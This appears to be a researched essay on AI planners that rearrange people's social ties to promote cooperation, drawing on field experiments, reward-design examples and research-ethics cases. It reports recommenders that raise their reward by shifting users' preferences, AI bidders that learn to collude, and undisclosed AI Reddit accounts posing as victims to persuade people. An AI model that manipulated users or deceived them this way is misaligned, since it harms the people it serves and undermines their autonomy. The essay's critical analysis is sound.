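First-year students at the US Air Force Academy belong to squadrons of about thirty. They live in adjacent rooms, eat, study and play sports together, and have little chance to mix with anyone else. The Academy had long assigned students to squadrons at random. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) analyzed the Academy's records and found that students with weak predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance exam. Their grades were about 0.05 points higher when the share of these high-scoring peers was ten percentage points higher. The average grade was 2.8.

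About 20% of students were on academic probation, and the Academy's leaders wanted to reduce that number, so they let the team use the finding to compose squadrons for the roughly 2,700 students who entered in 2007 and 2008. Half were randomly assigned to squadrons, as before, and an algorithm placed the other half. It maximized the number of high-scoring peers for the weak student who had the fewest, while keeping squadrons equal in size and spreading women, athletes and ethnic minorities evenly. Some of the resulting squadrons combined weak students with high scorers, and others consisted largely of middling students. On average, high scorers made up 38% of a weak student's peers, up from 28% in earlier years.

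| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted change in grade points | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The average grade across all students hardly changed. The algorithm improved the grades of middling students, but the students it was designed to help did worse.

The loss among the weakest third falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but it differs significantly from the gain that Carrell and colleagues had predicted. The evidence that the plan failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

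### How students undid the design

Squadron assignments determine who is nearby, but students choose their own friends. Carrell and colleagues later asked students to name up to five study partners and five friends from their first year. They compared the answers with a simulation in which everyone chose at random from their own squadron. The next table shows, in percentage points, how weak students in the designed squadrons differed from weak students in the random ones.

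| Share of a weak student's contacts | If students had chosen at random | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Study partners with high verbal scores | +10.3 | +6.4 |
| Friends with high verbal scores | +11.2 | +0.4 |
| Study partners who were also weak students | +12.5 | +17.1 |
| Friends who were also weak students | +13.5 | +20.1 |

Weak students had many more high scorers around them but befriended hardly any more of them. Removing the middling students had also made room for more weak students, so weak students could more easily find others like themselves. Strong students in these squadrons avoided weak ones too.

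These figures are rough because only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, but roommate records are consistent with them. When students could choose roommates in the second semester, weak students in the designed squadrons chose strong ones 9.5 percentage points less often than weak students elsewhere did. The make-up of the squadrons accounts for only 4.7 of those points.

Carrell and colleagues cannot rule out the related explanation that weak students benefit from strong peers only when middling students are also present. If so, the algorithm did harm by removing the middling students, whom it had treated as irrelevant.

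### Why the old data misled the algorithm

A weak student's gain from a squadron full of high scorers depends on how much each high-scoring friend helps and how likely the student is to make such friends. The Academy's records showed only the combined effect. The algorithm was based on the assumption that students would keep choosing friends the same way in the new squadrons, but they didn't. Carrell and colleagues subtitled an earlier version of their study "The Lucas Critique Meets Peer Effects", after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's responses to a new policy can change the patterns its designers relied on.

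More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. In the random squadrons that entered alongside the designed ones, high-scoring peers seemed to help weak students at least as much as before, so the estimate was still right for random groups. In earlier squadrons that happened to combine many weak and many strong students, the weak students had done slightly better than average on four of five measures, so there was no reason to expect a problem there either.

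This is a risk for any planner trained on data from ties it did not design. McKee and colleagues took that risk with their simulated players, yet their planner still worked with real people. This may be because a tie in the game is the interaction itself, so a player cannot accept a new neighbour and then ignore them. In an office or on a social platform, people can accept an introduction and never speak again, so a planner there would face the same problem as the Academy's algorithm.

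A planner could reduce this risk by recording which ties people use, and by learning from groups it had arranged itself, as Koster and colleagues' planner did in part. Smaller changes should also help, because their results stay closer to what the data cover. Carrell and colleagues deliberately allowed extreme sorting so that any effect would be easy to detect. However, they wrote that they saw no method that would make such predictions reliable.

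### Business groups that met every month

Arranged contact can work when it doesn't depend on particular people becoming friends. For *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) organised business associations for young firms in Nanchang, China. They randomly chose 1,500 of 2,820 firms, placed them in groups of about ten, and told the other 1,320 there was no room. The managers in each group met every month for a year, usually touring one member's firm and then talking for hours.

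By the end of the year, sales had grown about 8% more at firms in the groups than at the other firms. A year after the meetings ended, the difference was about 10%. Only about a quarter of the additional clients and suppliers came from inside the groups, so the members were not simply moving their business to one another.

Cai and Szeidl also sent 466 of the managers to a single meeting with a different group. The average manager found 0.3 business partners there, compared with about 1.5 in the regular group. Managers also said they would entrust roughly four times as much money in an imaginary investment to a member of their regular group as to someone from the single meeting. This suggests that an introduction, which is all a people recommender supplies, is worth much more if people then keep meeting.

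The organisers may also have solved a free-rider problem. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the average firm's extra profit was about twice the cost of the meetings, yet the managers had not set up such groups on their own. This may be because whoever organised a group would have done the work for everyone else's benefit.

The most direct evidence on cooperation comes from a test of whether managers shared useful news. The team told randomly chosen managers about a government grant, which could help a competitor's business, and about a savings product for personal use, which could not. Managers who weren't told about the grant were more likely to apply if someone in their group had been told. The increase was 41 percentage points in groups with few competitors and 20 points in groups with many. For the savings product, it was about 35 points in both kinds of group. Managers thus seem to have still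 shared news that could help a competitor's business with their rivals, but less often than other news.

A planner that assigned firms to groups could avoid some of this conflict by keeping direct competitors apart. But Cai and Szeidl found no sign that firms in groups with more competitors gained less overall, perhaps because similar firms also give each other better advice.

All of these firms had volunteered, and they could earn an official certificate by attending at least ten of the twelve meetings. Firms that had not responded to the invitation were about half as large. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who would rather be left alone, who are also the most likely to ignore a planner.

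### Teammates, opponents and strangers

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested arranged contact between people who, unlike the Nanchang managers, had a history of violence between them. Many Christians displaced by the Islamic State believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in its attacks. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams in two Iraqi cities for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team to receive either three extra Muslim players or extra Christian players.

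Compared with players on all-Christian teams, Christians with Muslim teammates were:

- 13 percentage points more likely to say that they would join a mixed team next season
- 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award
- 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims every week six months after the league

Mousa detected no effect on behaviour towards Muslims outside the league. Players with Muslim teammates were not clearly more likely to use a restaurant voucher in mainly Muslim Mosul, to attend a mixed dinner, or to give their one-dollar survey payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one.

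The new tolerance extended to players on other teams but does not seem to have reached people outside the league. Mousa points out that effort may explain part of this contrast, because voting for an award is easier than driving forty minutes to Mosul. But weekly training also takes effort, and it showed the largest effect. For many players, it probably meant continuing to train with people they already knew, although 15% of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

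The laboratory games could not have shown whether cooperation extended beyond the group, because their players had nobody outside it to interact with. If a planner makes people in one department or neighbourhood more cooperative with each other, they may still treat people in the next one as they did before.

The effects of contact also depend on what people do together. Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, randomly assigned Indian men to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams and randomised their opponents. Men who played alongside other castes made more friends across caste lines, traded more efficiently and favoured their own caste less. Playing against other castes generally reduced contact between them. A planner that records only whether two people have a tie would not distinguish teammates from opponents.

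Competition did not always worsen relations between groups. In Iraq, all-Christian teams played against mixed teams, and Mousa found neither rougher matches nor more prejudice among players on the all-Christian teams.

A planner may also have to choose between introducing people to many others briefly and introducing them to a few for longer. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, a page accompanying a talk about this research, summarises a 2024 field experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis. Meeting many members of another group corrected people's mistaken beliefs about it, while spending more time with one member built social and economic ties. Neither kind of contact fully changed how people treated the rest of the group. Longer contact looks more promising for getting people to help one another, which also fits the difference between one meeting and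 twelve in Nanchang.

### Ties that nobody set out to change

An intervention can also change ties between people who took no part in it. In *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024) studied microfinance, or small loans to poor households. In 2006 a lender planned to enter 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, but a series of crises halted its expansion after it had reached 43. The team had mapped the social networks in all 75 villages beforehand and mapped them again in 2012.

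The chance that any two households had a tie fell by 11% in the villages with microfinance, relative to the others. Banerjee and colleagues used a machine-learning model to predict which households in every village were likely to borrow. An existing tie between two unlikely borrowers was 5.8 percentage points less likely to survive in a village with microfinance. These ties disappeared at least as often as ties that involved likely borrowers, so borrowers dropping neighbours they no longer needed for loans cannot explain the whole decline. Ties used for giving advice declined along with those used for lending.

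The lender had not chosen its first villages at random, so this comparison assumes that the two sets of villages would otherwise have changed in similar ways. The team then studied Hyderabad, where another lender had first entered 52 randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 104, and the rest two years later. Six years after the first loans, when microfinance had largely disappeared from the city, the early neighbourhoods had 22% fewer ties between unlikely borrowers than the later ones. The agreement between the two studies makes the finding much more credible, especially since the team formed its hypotheses before looking at the Hyderabad network data.

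To explain the losses, Banerjee and colleagues propose that people keep up many ties by going to a shared place, such as a town square or a tea shop, and seeing who is there. Once borrowers have another source of money, they go less often. Others then have less reason to go, because they are less likely to meet someone who could lend to them, so they also see less of one another.

When people visit the tea shop less often, their meetings there can fall by a larger proportion than their visits. Suppose that two people who don't borrow each visit on half of all days, independently of each other. They meet there on 25% of days. If each starts going on only 40% of days, they meet on 16%. Their visits have fallen by a fifth and their meetings by more than a third, although neither decided to see less of the other.

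These losses led unlikely borrowers in both places to borrow less from friends and other informal sources. In Hyderabad, their spending also became more sensitive to swings in their income, which meant they had less protection against a bad month. Likely borrowers there saw little change.

The lenders did not set out to rearrange ties, so these studies don't show how often a planner would cause similar losses. But a planner could cause them in the same way, by drawing well-connected people away from the places where others meet them. To detect these losses, its designers would have to follow people who never received a suggestion, as well as those who did, and ask about kinds of help the planner was not trying to change. The losses would not appear in the record of accepted suggestions or in a survey of the people it advised.

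## What the planner should be told to maximise

A planner trained by reinforcement learning learns to maximise a numerical reward, so its designers have to express "more cooperation" as a number. McKee and colleagues used a combination of players' capital and the quality of the recommendations, and LinkedIn's recommender combined three weighted predictions. Designers could reasonably choose many other goals, and different goals can lead to very different networks even in a group of four.

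### Four people and three goals

Suppose four people play the network cooperation game with the usual payoffs. In arrangement A, everyone is tied to everyone else, and one person defects. Each cooperator pays 3 × $0.05 = $0.15 and receives $0.20 from the other two cooperators, which leaves $0.05. The defector receives $0.30 and pays nothing.

In B, the defector has no ties, and the three cooperators keep their ties to one another. Each cooperator pays $0.10 and receives $0.20. In C, the four people form two separate pairs, and all of them cooperate. Each pays $0.05 and receives $0.10.

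| Arrangement | Cooperation rate | Group's total gain per round | Each cooperator's gain | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all connected, one defects | 75% | $0.45 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| B: defector isolated | 75% | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.00 |
| C: two pairs, all cooperate | 100% | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.05 |

A planner that maximised the cooperation rate would choose C, where the group earns the least. If it maximised total earnings, it would choose A, where two thirds of the money goes to the defector. If it maximised cooperators' earnings, it would choose B, which leaves one person with no ties.

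The result can also depend on which players the designers count. If they left out players without neighbours, as in Shirado and Christakis's game, the cooperation rate in B would be 100%.

If the fourth person cooperated and everyone stayed connected, each person would earn $0.15 a round and the group $0.60, and all three goals would favour that network. The best choice therefore depends on what the defector will do next. If one round of isolation led the defector to return and cooperate from then on, the group would earn $0.15 less than in A in the first round and $0.15 more in every later one, so it would be ahead from the third round. A planner that counted only the next round's earnings would never try this, while one that counted many future rounds might readily isolate people because of a prediction that could be wrong.

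### How reducing disagreement can divide a network

Some goals that sound harmless backfire once people react to the planner. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) gives an example from a model of opinions. Each person has a fixed private opinion between −1 and 1. They express an average of that opinion and the opinions their contacts express, with closer contacts counting for more.

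An administrator, who stands in for a platform's algorithm, strengthens some ties and weakens others to reduce disagreement. For each tie, disagreement is the squared difference between the two people's expressed opinions, multiplied by the strength of the tie. People then adjust their opinions to their new contacts, the administrator adjusts the ties again, and the process repeats. Polarisation instead measures how far opinions are spread across the whole network, including between people who have no contact.

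Chitra and Musco ran this model on networks of 548 Twitter users and 556 Reddit users. They capped how much the administrator could change the network and kept each person's total amount of contact fixed. When the cap was half the size of the original network, polarisation by their measure rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. Disagreement, which the administrator was trying to reduce, also rose on Reddit.

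A simpler case shows how this can happen. Two equally sized groups have private opinions of 1 and −1, and each person has *k* ties to the other group. Their members then express opinions of 1/(2*k* + 1) and −1/(2*k* + 1), by Chitra and Musco's formula. Ties within a group make no difference, because everyone there already agrees.

| Ties to the other group, per person | Expressed opinions | Polarisation, as a share of the maximum | Disagreement per person |
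|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.09 | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 0 | ±1 | 100% | 0 |

If people start with five ties to the other group, the administrator finds the two groups' opinions at ±0.09. If opinions stayed there, moving four of the five ties inside each person's own group would cut disagreement from 0.08 to 0.02. But the groups then moderate each other less, so their opinions move apart to ±0.33 and disagreement rises to 0.22. The administrator responds by cutting the last tie, which splits the network in two and brings disagreement to zero.

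The huge increases on Twitter and Reddit are probably partly due to those users being close to agreement at the start. Chitra and Musco also had to make rough estimates of private opinions from people's posts, and they acknowledge that other researchers dispute how much recommenders divide real networks. Still, a planner for cooperation could make the same mistake. If its goal were to minimise friction, measured by the number of ties between cooperators and defectors, it could fully achieve that goal by cutting all of those ties, leaving defectors connected only to one another.

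The model also includes a simple remedy, which penalises the administrator for concentrating people's contact on a few ties. The penalty grows with the sum of the squared tie strengths, which is 10 when ten units of contact are spread evenly over ten people and 50 when they are split evenly between two. With this penalty, polarisation rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%.

The penalty wouldn't transfer directly to the cooperation game, where all ties have the same strength. There, the penalty would discourage the planner from creating ties at all. Designers would need a different penalty, perhaps one for dividing the group into parts with little contact between them.

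### Cooperation that harms outsiders

In the cooperation game, only group members gain or lose money, but in real life people can cooperate at someone else's expense. In arrangement A, cooperators provide nine benefits a round, each adding five cents to the group's total. If each benefit also cost an outsider six cents, the group would gain $0.45 a round and the outsider would lose $0.54. A planner that counted only the members' earnings would still encourage this cooperation.

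When bidders in an auction collude, they cooperate at the seller's expense. Each bidder can gain by outbidding the others, but all of them do better if they all keep their bids low. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulation in which AI bidders that met repeatedly learned to collude. They did so more often when winners paid their own bid than when winners paid the second-highest bid. A planner that helped competing firms trust one another might also help them fix prices.

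*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) reports that people also cheat more when they can share the profit. In the main test, twenty pairs in Germany played twenty rounds each. The first player privately rolled a die and reported the result. The second player saw this report, then rolled privately and reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise neither earned anything.

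Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds on average. The pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, compared with 55% for people who played both roles alone. Based on these reports, each player earned an average of €4.28 a round instead of the €0.58 they would have earned by being honest, and the difference came out of the experimenters' budget. Half of the second players reported a match in every round, including all five whose partners had reported only sixes.

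When the second player received a fixed €1, matches fell to about 42%. Many second players were thus willing to lie just to benefit their partner, but sharing the profit made lying much more common. Weisel and Shalvi got similar results when they repeated both versions in the United Kingdom.

Later evidence mostly supports them. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* mentions an independent replication that found a smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty* reports that children who rolled dice for stickers were also more likely to cheat when they benefited together. But *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that commitment to another person had no effect on dishonesty. Loyalty may therefore matter less than sharing the profit from the lie.

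A planner that measured success by what partners earned together would rate the most dishonest pairs as the best matches. Its designers could subtract outsiders' losses from the reward, but they would first have to detect those losses. Weisel and Shalvi could estimate the amount of lying only because they knew how often two dice match by chance, and a planner for a trade association would have no such benchmark.

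### When the reward is acceptance

Systems that recommend people to connect with already favour suggestions that users are likely to accept. A system trained over a long period to maximise acceptance can also increase its reward by changing what users want, so a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily show that it respects their preferences.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why rewarding a recommender for long-term engagement can lead it to change users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content is available for them, so the recommender earns more reward by moving users towards them. In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users with varied tastes towards nearly the same preferences. A recommender that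 optimised only for the next choice had the same effect to a lesser degree.

A planner rewarded for accepted suggestions would score higher if people became less choosy about their social ties, since those who will accept anyone are the easiest to satisfy. McKee and colleagues' planner could not have learned to change people's standards, because its simulated players had fixed acceptance rates, but a planner trained on real users' responses over many months might learn to do so.

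Carroll and colleagues propose predicting these changes before a recommender goes into use, with a model trained on users' past behaviour. Designers would compare the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, such as those the same users would develop under random recommendations. If a suggested contact is worth 9 to a user whose tastes the system has influenced, but would be worth only 2 to the same user with safe preferences, the difference of 7 counts against the system. In the simulation, a recommender trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

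The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it also discourages some harmless changes. This is a bigger problem for a planner meant to increase cooperation, because people who received no suggestions in McKee and colleagues' static networks became less cooperative over time. If that is the natural course, a planner that made people more willing to help one another would move them away from it, and could be penalised for manipulation because it succeeded. Designers would have to decide which changes in people are good, a decision Carroll and colleagues hoped to avoid by using safe shifts.

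### The same methods with the opposite goal

Whoever controls a planner can also use it to reduce cooperation. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants designed to raise or lower cooperation by giving advice instead of rearranging ties. The 1,283 participants played five rounds in groups of about five. Each round, everyone received ten tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of six per player to prevent an imaginary flood. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept.

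In most of the groups, players chose a contribution, chatted with an assistant for at least thirty seconds, and could then change it. The assistant encouraged either higher or lower contributions. The personalised versions also used a questionnaire about how the player preferred to divide money with others.

| Assistant | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group met its target | Average bonus |
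|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 of 5 | $0.68 |
| Cooperative | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants added about half a successful round per game, and the selfish ones removed between 1.2 and 1.7. The benefit faded after the first round, but the damage lasted throughout the game. People who received the selfish advice also ended up poorer on average, because their groups failed so often.

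The experiment's design may explain some of this imbalance. Groups without an assistant already met the target three quarters of the time, so an assistant had more room to lower that rate than to raise it. The selfish assistant also typically suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested giving only about one more. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people are naturally easier to persuade towards selfishness, but it does show that changing an assistant's instructions can be enough to make a helpful system harmful.

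Designers could just as easily reward a planner for lowering cooperation as for raising it. McKee and colleagues drove cooperation down quickly with a planner that only tried to create as many ties as possible. An employer who wanted to stop workers from organising might lower cooperation deliberately, by separating the people most willing to take part.

### Adding equality to the goal

One response to these problems is to reward a planner for equality as well as wealth. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise total income multiplied by equality. It measured equality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises as incomes diverge.

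The fourth column of the next table shows the four-person example's scores under a goal of this kind, with equality defined as one minus the Gini coefficient. The last column uses a common adjustment for small groups. The Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.75 among four people, so the adjustment divides it by 0.75 to make the maximum 1.

| Arrangement | Total gain | Gini coefficient | Total × equality | Total × equality, adjusted |
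|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all connected, one defects | $0.45 | 0.417 | 0.263 | 0.200 |
| B: defector isolated | $0.30 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| C: two pairs, all cooperate | $0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The planner would still choose A, the least equal arrangement, under the first formula. Under the second, the three arrangements tie. If equality had any more weight than it does in the second formula, the planner would choose C, which leaves everyone equal but the group poor. The choice of formula, a technical detail that few members would notice, can therefore change which network the planner builds. Neither formula accounts for why incomes differ. In A the odd one out earns more by free riding, and in B the same person earns less because the others have left.

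The AI Economist's planner also produced surprising results, setting tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. The simulated government shared the revenue equally, so the poor didn't necessarily end up worse off, but Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that such a policy would be politically acceptable. The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. People might similarly learn when a planner rewards cooperation, and cooperate only then.

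Rewarding the planner for equality may matter less where most people cooperate. Inequality was low under McKee and colleagues' trained planner, although the reward they describe had no separate term for equality.

### A guaranteed minimum of contact

A planner's designers could instead forbid it to isolate anyone. In the four-person example, this rules out B. The closest alternative is to keep the three cooperators connected and tie the defector to just one of them. That cooperator earns $0.05, while the other two cooperators and the defector earn $0.10 each. The total is $0.35, five cents more than in B. If the cooperators took turns having the tie to the defector, keeping the fourth person in the group would cost each of them less than two cents a round on average.

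A minimum number of ties would not be enough, however, because in a larger group a defector whose only neighbour is another defector meets it but earns nothing. Chitra and Musco's administrator split networks even though everyone kept the same total amount of contact. A useful guarantee would therefore have to include contact with people who cooperate. The trained planner came close to this by moving defectors into small, cooperative neighbourhoods.

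A planner that only makes recommendations can't guarantee such contact, because the cooperators may refuse. Outside the game, they may have good reasons to refuse, and some people, such as adults who prey on children, should not get the contact they want. A rule against isolation would need exceptions, and someone would have to decide who they apply to.

### Letting people vote

Designers could also avoid choosing a goal by training the planner to win votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a game about sharing money. In each round, one player received ten coins and three others received between two and ten each. Players could invest coins in a common fund, which grew by 60%, and the planner then decided how to divide it.

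The team first trained simulated players to imitate how people played and voted, and then trained the planner to win the simulated players' votes. 2,508 real people then played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The outcome affected their earnings, because they played four more rounds after the vote.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI planner |
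|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player invested | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins each player invested | 54.5% |

The planner did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian rule when the other three players received only two coins each. In another test, it won 62.4% of the vote against people who had practised dividing the fund and were paid for each vote they won.

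The planner's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who invested less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that penalise free riders. McKee and colleagues' trained planner increased cooperation, but defectors earned more than cooperators on average, so the cooperators might still have voted for a stricter rule.

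Suppose the people in the four-person example vote for whichever arrangement pays them more, much as Koster and colleagues' simulated players did. In a vote between A and B, the three cooperators would choose B, which isolates the fourth person, even though the group earns 50% more in A. B would also beat C by three votes to one. A planner trained only to win majority votes would therefore choose B, the only arrangement that leaves someone with nothing.

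Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's goal, as many countries do in their laws. In their game, the minority also had some power. They trained another planner on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player then stopped investing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of participants preferred the original planner. A defector in the cooperation game has no such power, because they already contribute nothing, so the majority loses little by cutting them off.

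Designers still influence the result by choosing which rules people vote on. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method that reduces this influence. It starts with random rules, lets people play and vote, and retrains the planner on the results. After about seven cycles, the planner's rule was more popular than strong rivals that people had devised. But the method doesn't protect people who lose the vote, and participants who know the planner will learn from them may act strategically to influence it. It also doesn't settle who should have a vote, which is partly a question of authority.

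### Rules that people can read

The people affected by a planner can hardly object to what it is doing if they can't tell what that is. McKee and colleagues showed that a short table of probabilities worked as well as the neural network it imitated, so transparency need not reduce cooperation. Koster and colleagues gave their planner no memory, which kept its rule simple enough to show in a two-dimensional chart. Participants found this planner more transparent and predictable than the one trained on purely self-interested players.

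Giving the planner no memory also protects privacy, because it can't keep a record of what each person has done, but it makes habitual free riders harder to recognise.

Published rules are also easier to exploit. According to McKee and colleagues' table, the planner has a 4.8% chance in the first round of recommending cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector. A player with five cooperating neighbours could work out that defecting in that round saves $0.25 and leads, on average, to only about 0.24 recommendations to cut a tie. If many players reasoned this way, the planner's early leniency might stop working. Designers could make the first rounds stricter, but they would lose any benefit of the leniency.

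McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain a more complicated planner to the people it advises. This would keep any advantage the complexity brings, but people would have to trust that the explanation was accurate. They can check a simple rule themselves by working through a case like the one with four people and seeing who ends up with what. The table would not show why the designers chose it, but some bad purposes would be obvious. For example, if it recommended breaking ties between people who had both just cooperated, the designers would find it hard to argue that they were trying to help.

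## Consent, authority and law

Even if a planner has a sensible goal and a rule that people can read, its operator may have no right to run it. Participants in the studies by McKee and colleagues and by Shirado and Christakis had given a kind of permission by signing up. In a workplace, in a housing block or on a social platform, someone would have to decide who must agree and what they must agree to.

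### Is it enough to be able to say no?

McKee and colleagues point out that their planner could only make recommendations. They treat people's decisions to accept or reject its advice as a "revealed preference", meaning evidence of what they want. There is a good case that being free to refuse is enough. Someone who refuses a suggestion keeps the ties they had, and friends often advise one another about relationships without anybody's permission.

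Letting people refuse suggestions works best when they can judge each suggestion on its own. But a planner's effects come from many suggestions together, and nobody who receives one can see the rest. Suppose a planner privately advises each of Dana's five neighbours to drop her, and repeats the advice every round to those who haven't. Each neighbour has an even chance of following it each time. The chance that Dana has lost all five ties is 3% after one round and 72% after four. Every neighbour was free to refuse and none decided to isolate her, but some might have refused if they had known that the other four were getting the same advice.

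The planner also controls which choices people get. In McKee and colleagues' game, ties changed only when a player accepted a recommendation, so a player who wanted to leave a particular neighbour had to wait for the planner to suggest it. The trained planner almost never suggested a tie between two defectors, so two defectors who wanted a tie could rarely form one. People on a platform have more freedom, because they can search for each other and end ties whenever they like, but the system still determines which ties it suggests to them.

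In Shirado and Christakis's game, one player could make or break a tie without the other's agreement. The main text of McKee and colleagues' article does not specify whether both players had to accept a new tie, so anyone copying the design would have to decide whether to require this.

Requiring both people to agree to a new tie would protect cooperators from neighbours they didn't want. Requiring both to agree to end a tie would be much worse, since it would let a person hold on to someone who wanted to leave. But a person who gets dropped could reasonably ask to know whether a system advised the people around them, and on what grounds. In Dana's case, that would at least let her tell whether five people had each decided independently to drop her or had acted on one program's advice.

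The participants in both experiments gave consent before the first round, and ethics committees at Yale and Google DeepMind reviewed the plans. Most of Shirado and Christakis's players didn't know they were playing with bots, but they knew they were in a study, whereas platform users often don't know when they are in one.

### Facebook, LinkedIn and the terms of service

In 2014 Facebook researchers and academics published an experiment on 689,003 users. For a week, Facebook had changed how many emotionally positive or negative posts appeared in their News Feeds, to see whether moods spread between people. The experiment found that users who saw fewer negative posts went on to use slightly more positive words themselves.

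The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. According to *Emotional Contagion* in Bit by Bit, critics were outraged mainly by the lack of any consent beyond the standard terms and of meaningful outside ethical review. The journal, PNAS, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which noted questions about informed consent and about whether users had a chance to opt out.

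Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, said its ethics board had not needed to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment independently. Facebook, as a company, did not answer to such a board. As a result, no ethics board reviewed the research, and neither institution asked the users for consent.

LinkedIn's experiments, described earlier, changed whom people were likely to meet, whereas Facebook had changed what people saw of their friends. When the results appeared in 2022, the New York Times asked, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, whether members knew they could be part of such tests. LinkedIn replied that it had acted consistently with its user agreement, privacy policy and members' settings, and had used "noninvasive" methods "without any experimentation on members".

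LinkedIn randomly assigned people to different versions of its recommender, and the published study called them "experimental subjects". The company's policies barred outside researchers from experimenting on members and disclosed that LinkedIn might use personal data to study workplace trends, but neither policy explicitly disclosed that LinkedIn might run experiments on members.

The LinkedIn study found that different versions of "People You May Know" led to different job outcomes, so some people must have had a less useful version, and they will never know. Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn researcher and co-author, said that the tests had put no one at a disadvantage in finding a job. He is partly right, because nobody knew beforehand which version would help most, so LinkedIn did not knowingly give anyone a worse one. Sinan Aral, the study's senior author, said that the purpose was to find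 a better algorithm and then give it to everyone. LinkedIn told the Times that it had not changed "People You May Know" as a result of the study, although it had used the findings in other features.

*Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (Straub and Burton, 2025) describes a similar case in which prominent economists promoted a random selection of young researchers' papers on social media. The promoted researchers received more views and more job offers. An experiment on social ties that matter will tend to produce winners and losers like this, because there would be little to measure if nobody's prospects changed.

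Medical trials also give some patients the less effective treatment, but the patients have agreed to take that chance. The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* argues that people should at least know that they are subjects. If knowing the details would spoil the result, researchers can withhold them when asking people to join a study, and explain everything afterwards. LinkedIn neither asked its members to join nor explained the study to them afterwards. They had only a user agreement whose main part runs to 14 pages. Straub and Burton say that university ethics committees are right not to count acceptance of a platform's terms as informed consent.

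Another weakness of LinkedIn's user agreement is that it covers members individually, although each suggestion involves at least two of them. When the recommender stopped showing a member to distant acquaintances, that member was affected as much as the person looking at the suggestions. Effects can also spread further than planned. Straub and Burton cite an experiment in which researchers publicly corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The users then shared more low-quality and more toxic content, which their followers, who were not part of the experiment, could see.

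### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could persuade people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

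To personalise some comments, the researchers had one model guess a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts and pass the guesses to the model that wrote the reply. The forum's moderators explained this to users in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), which says that the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without first consulting the commission.

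The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but defended the experiment. They said people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views, that a human had checked every comment for harm, and that telling users would have made the study unfeasible. The university at first supported publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

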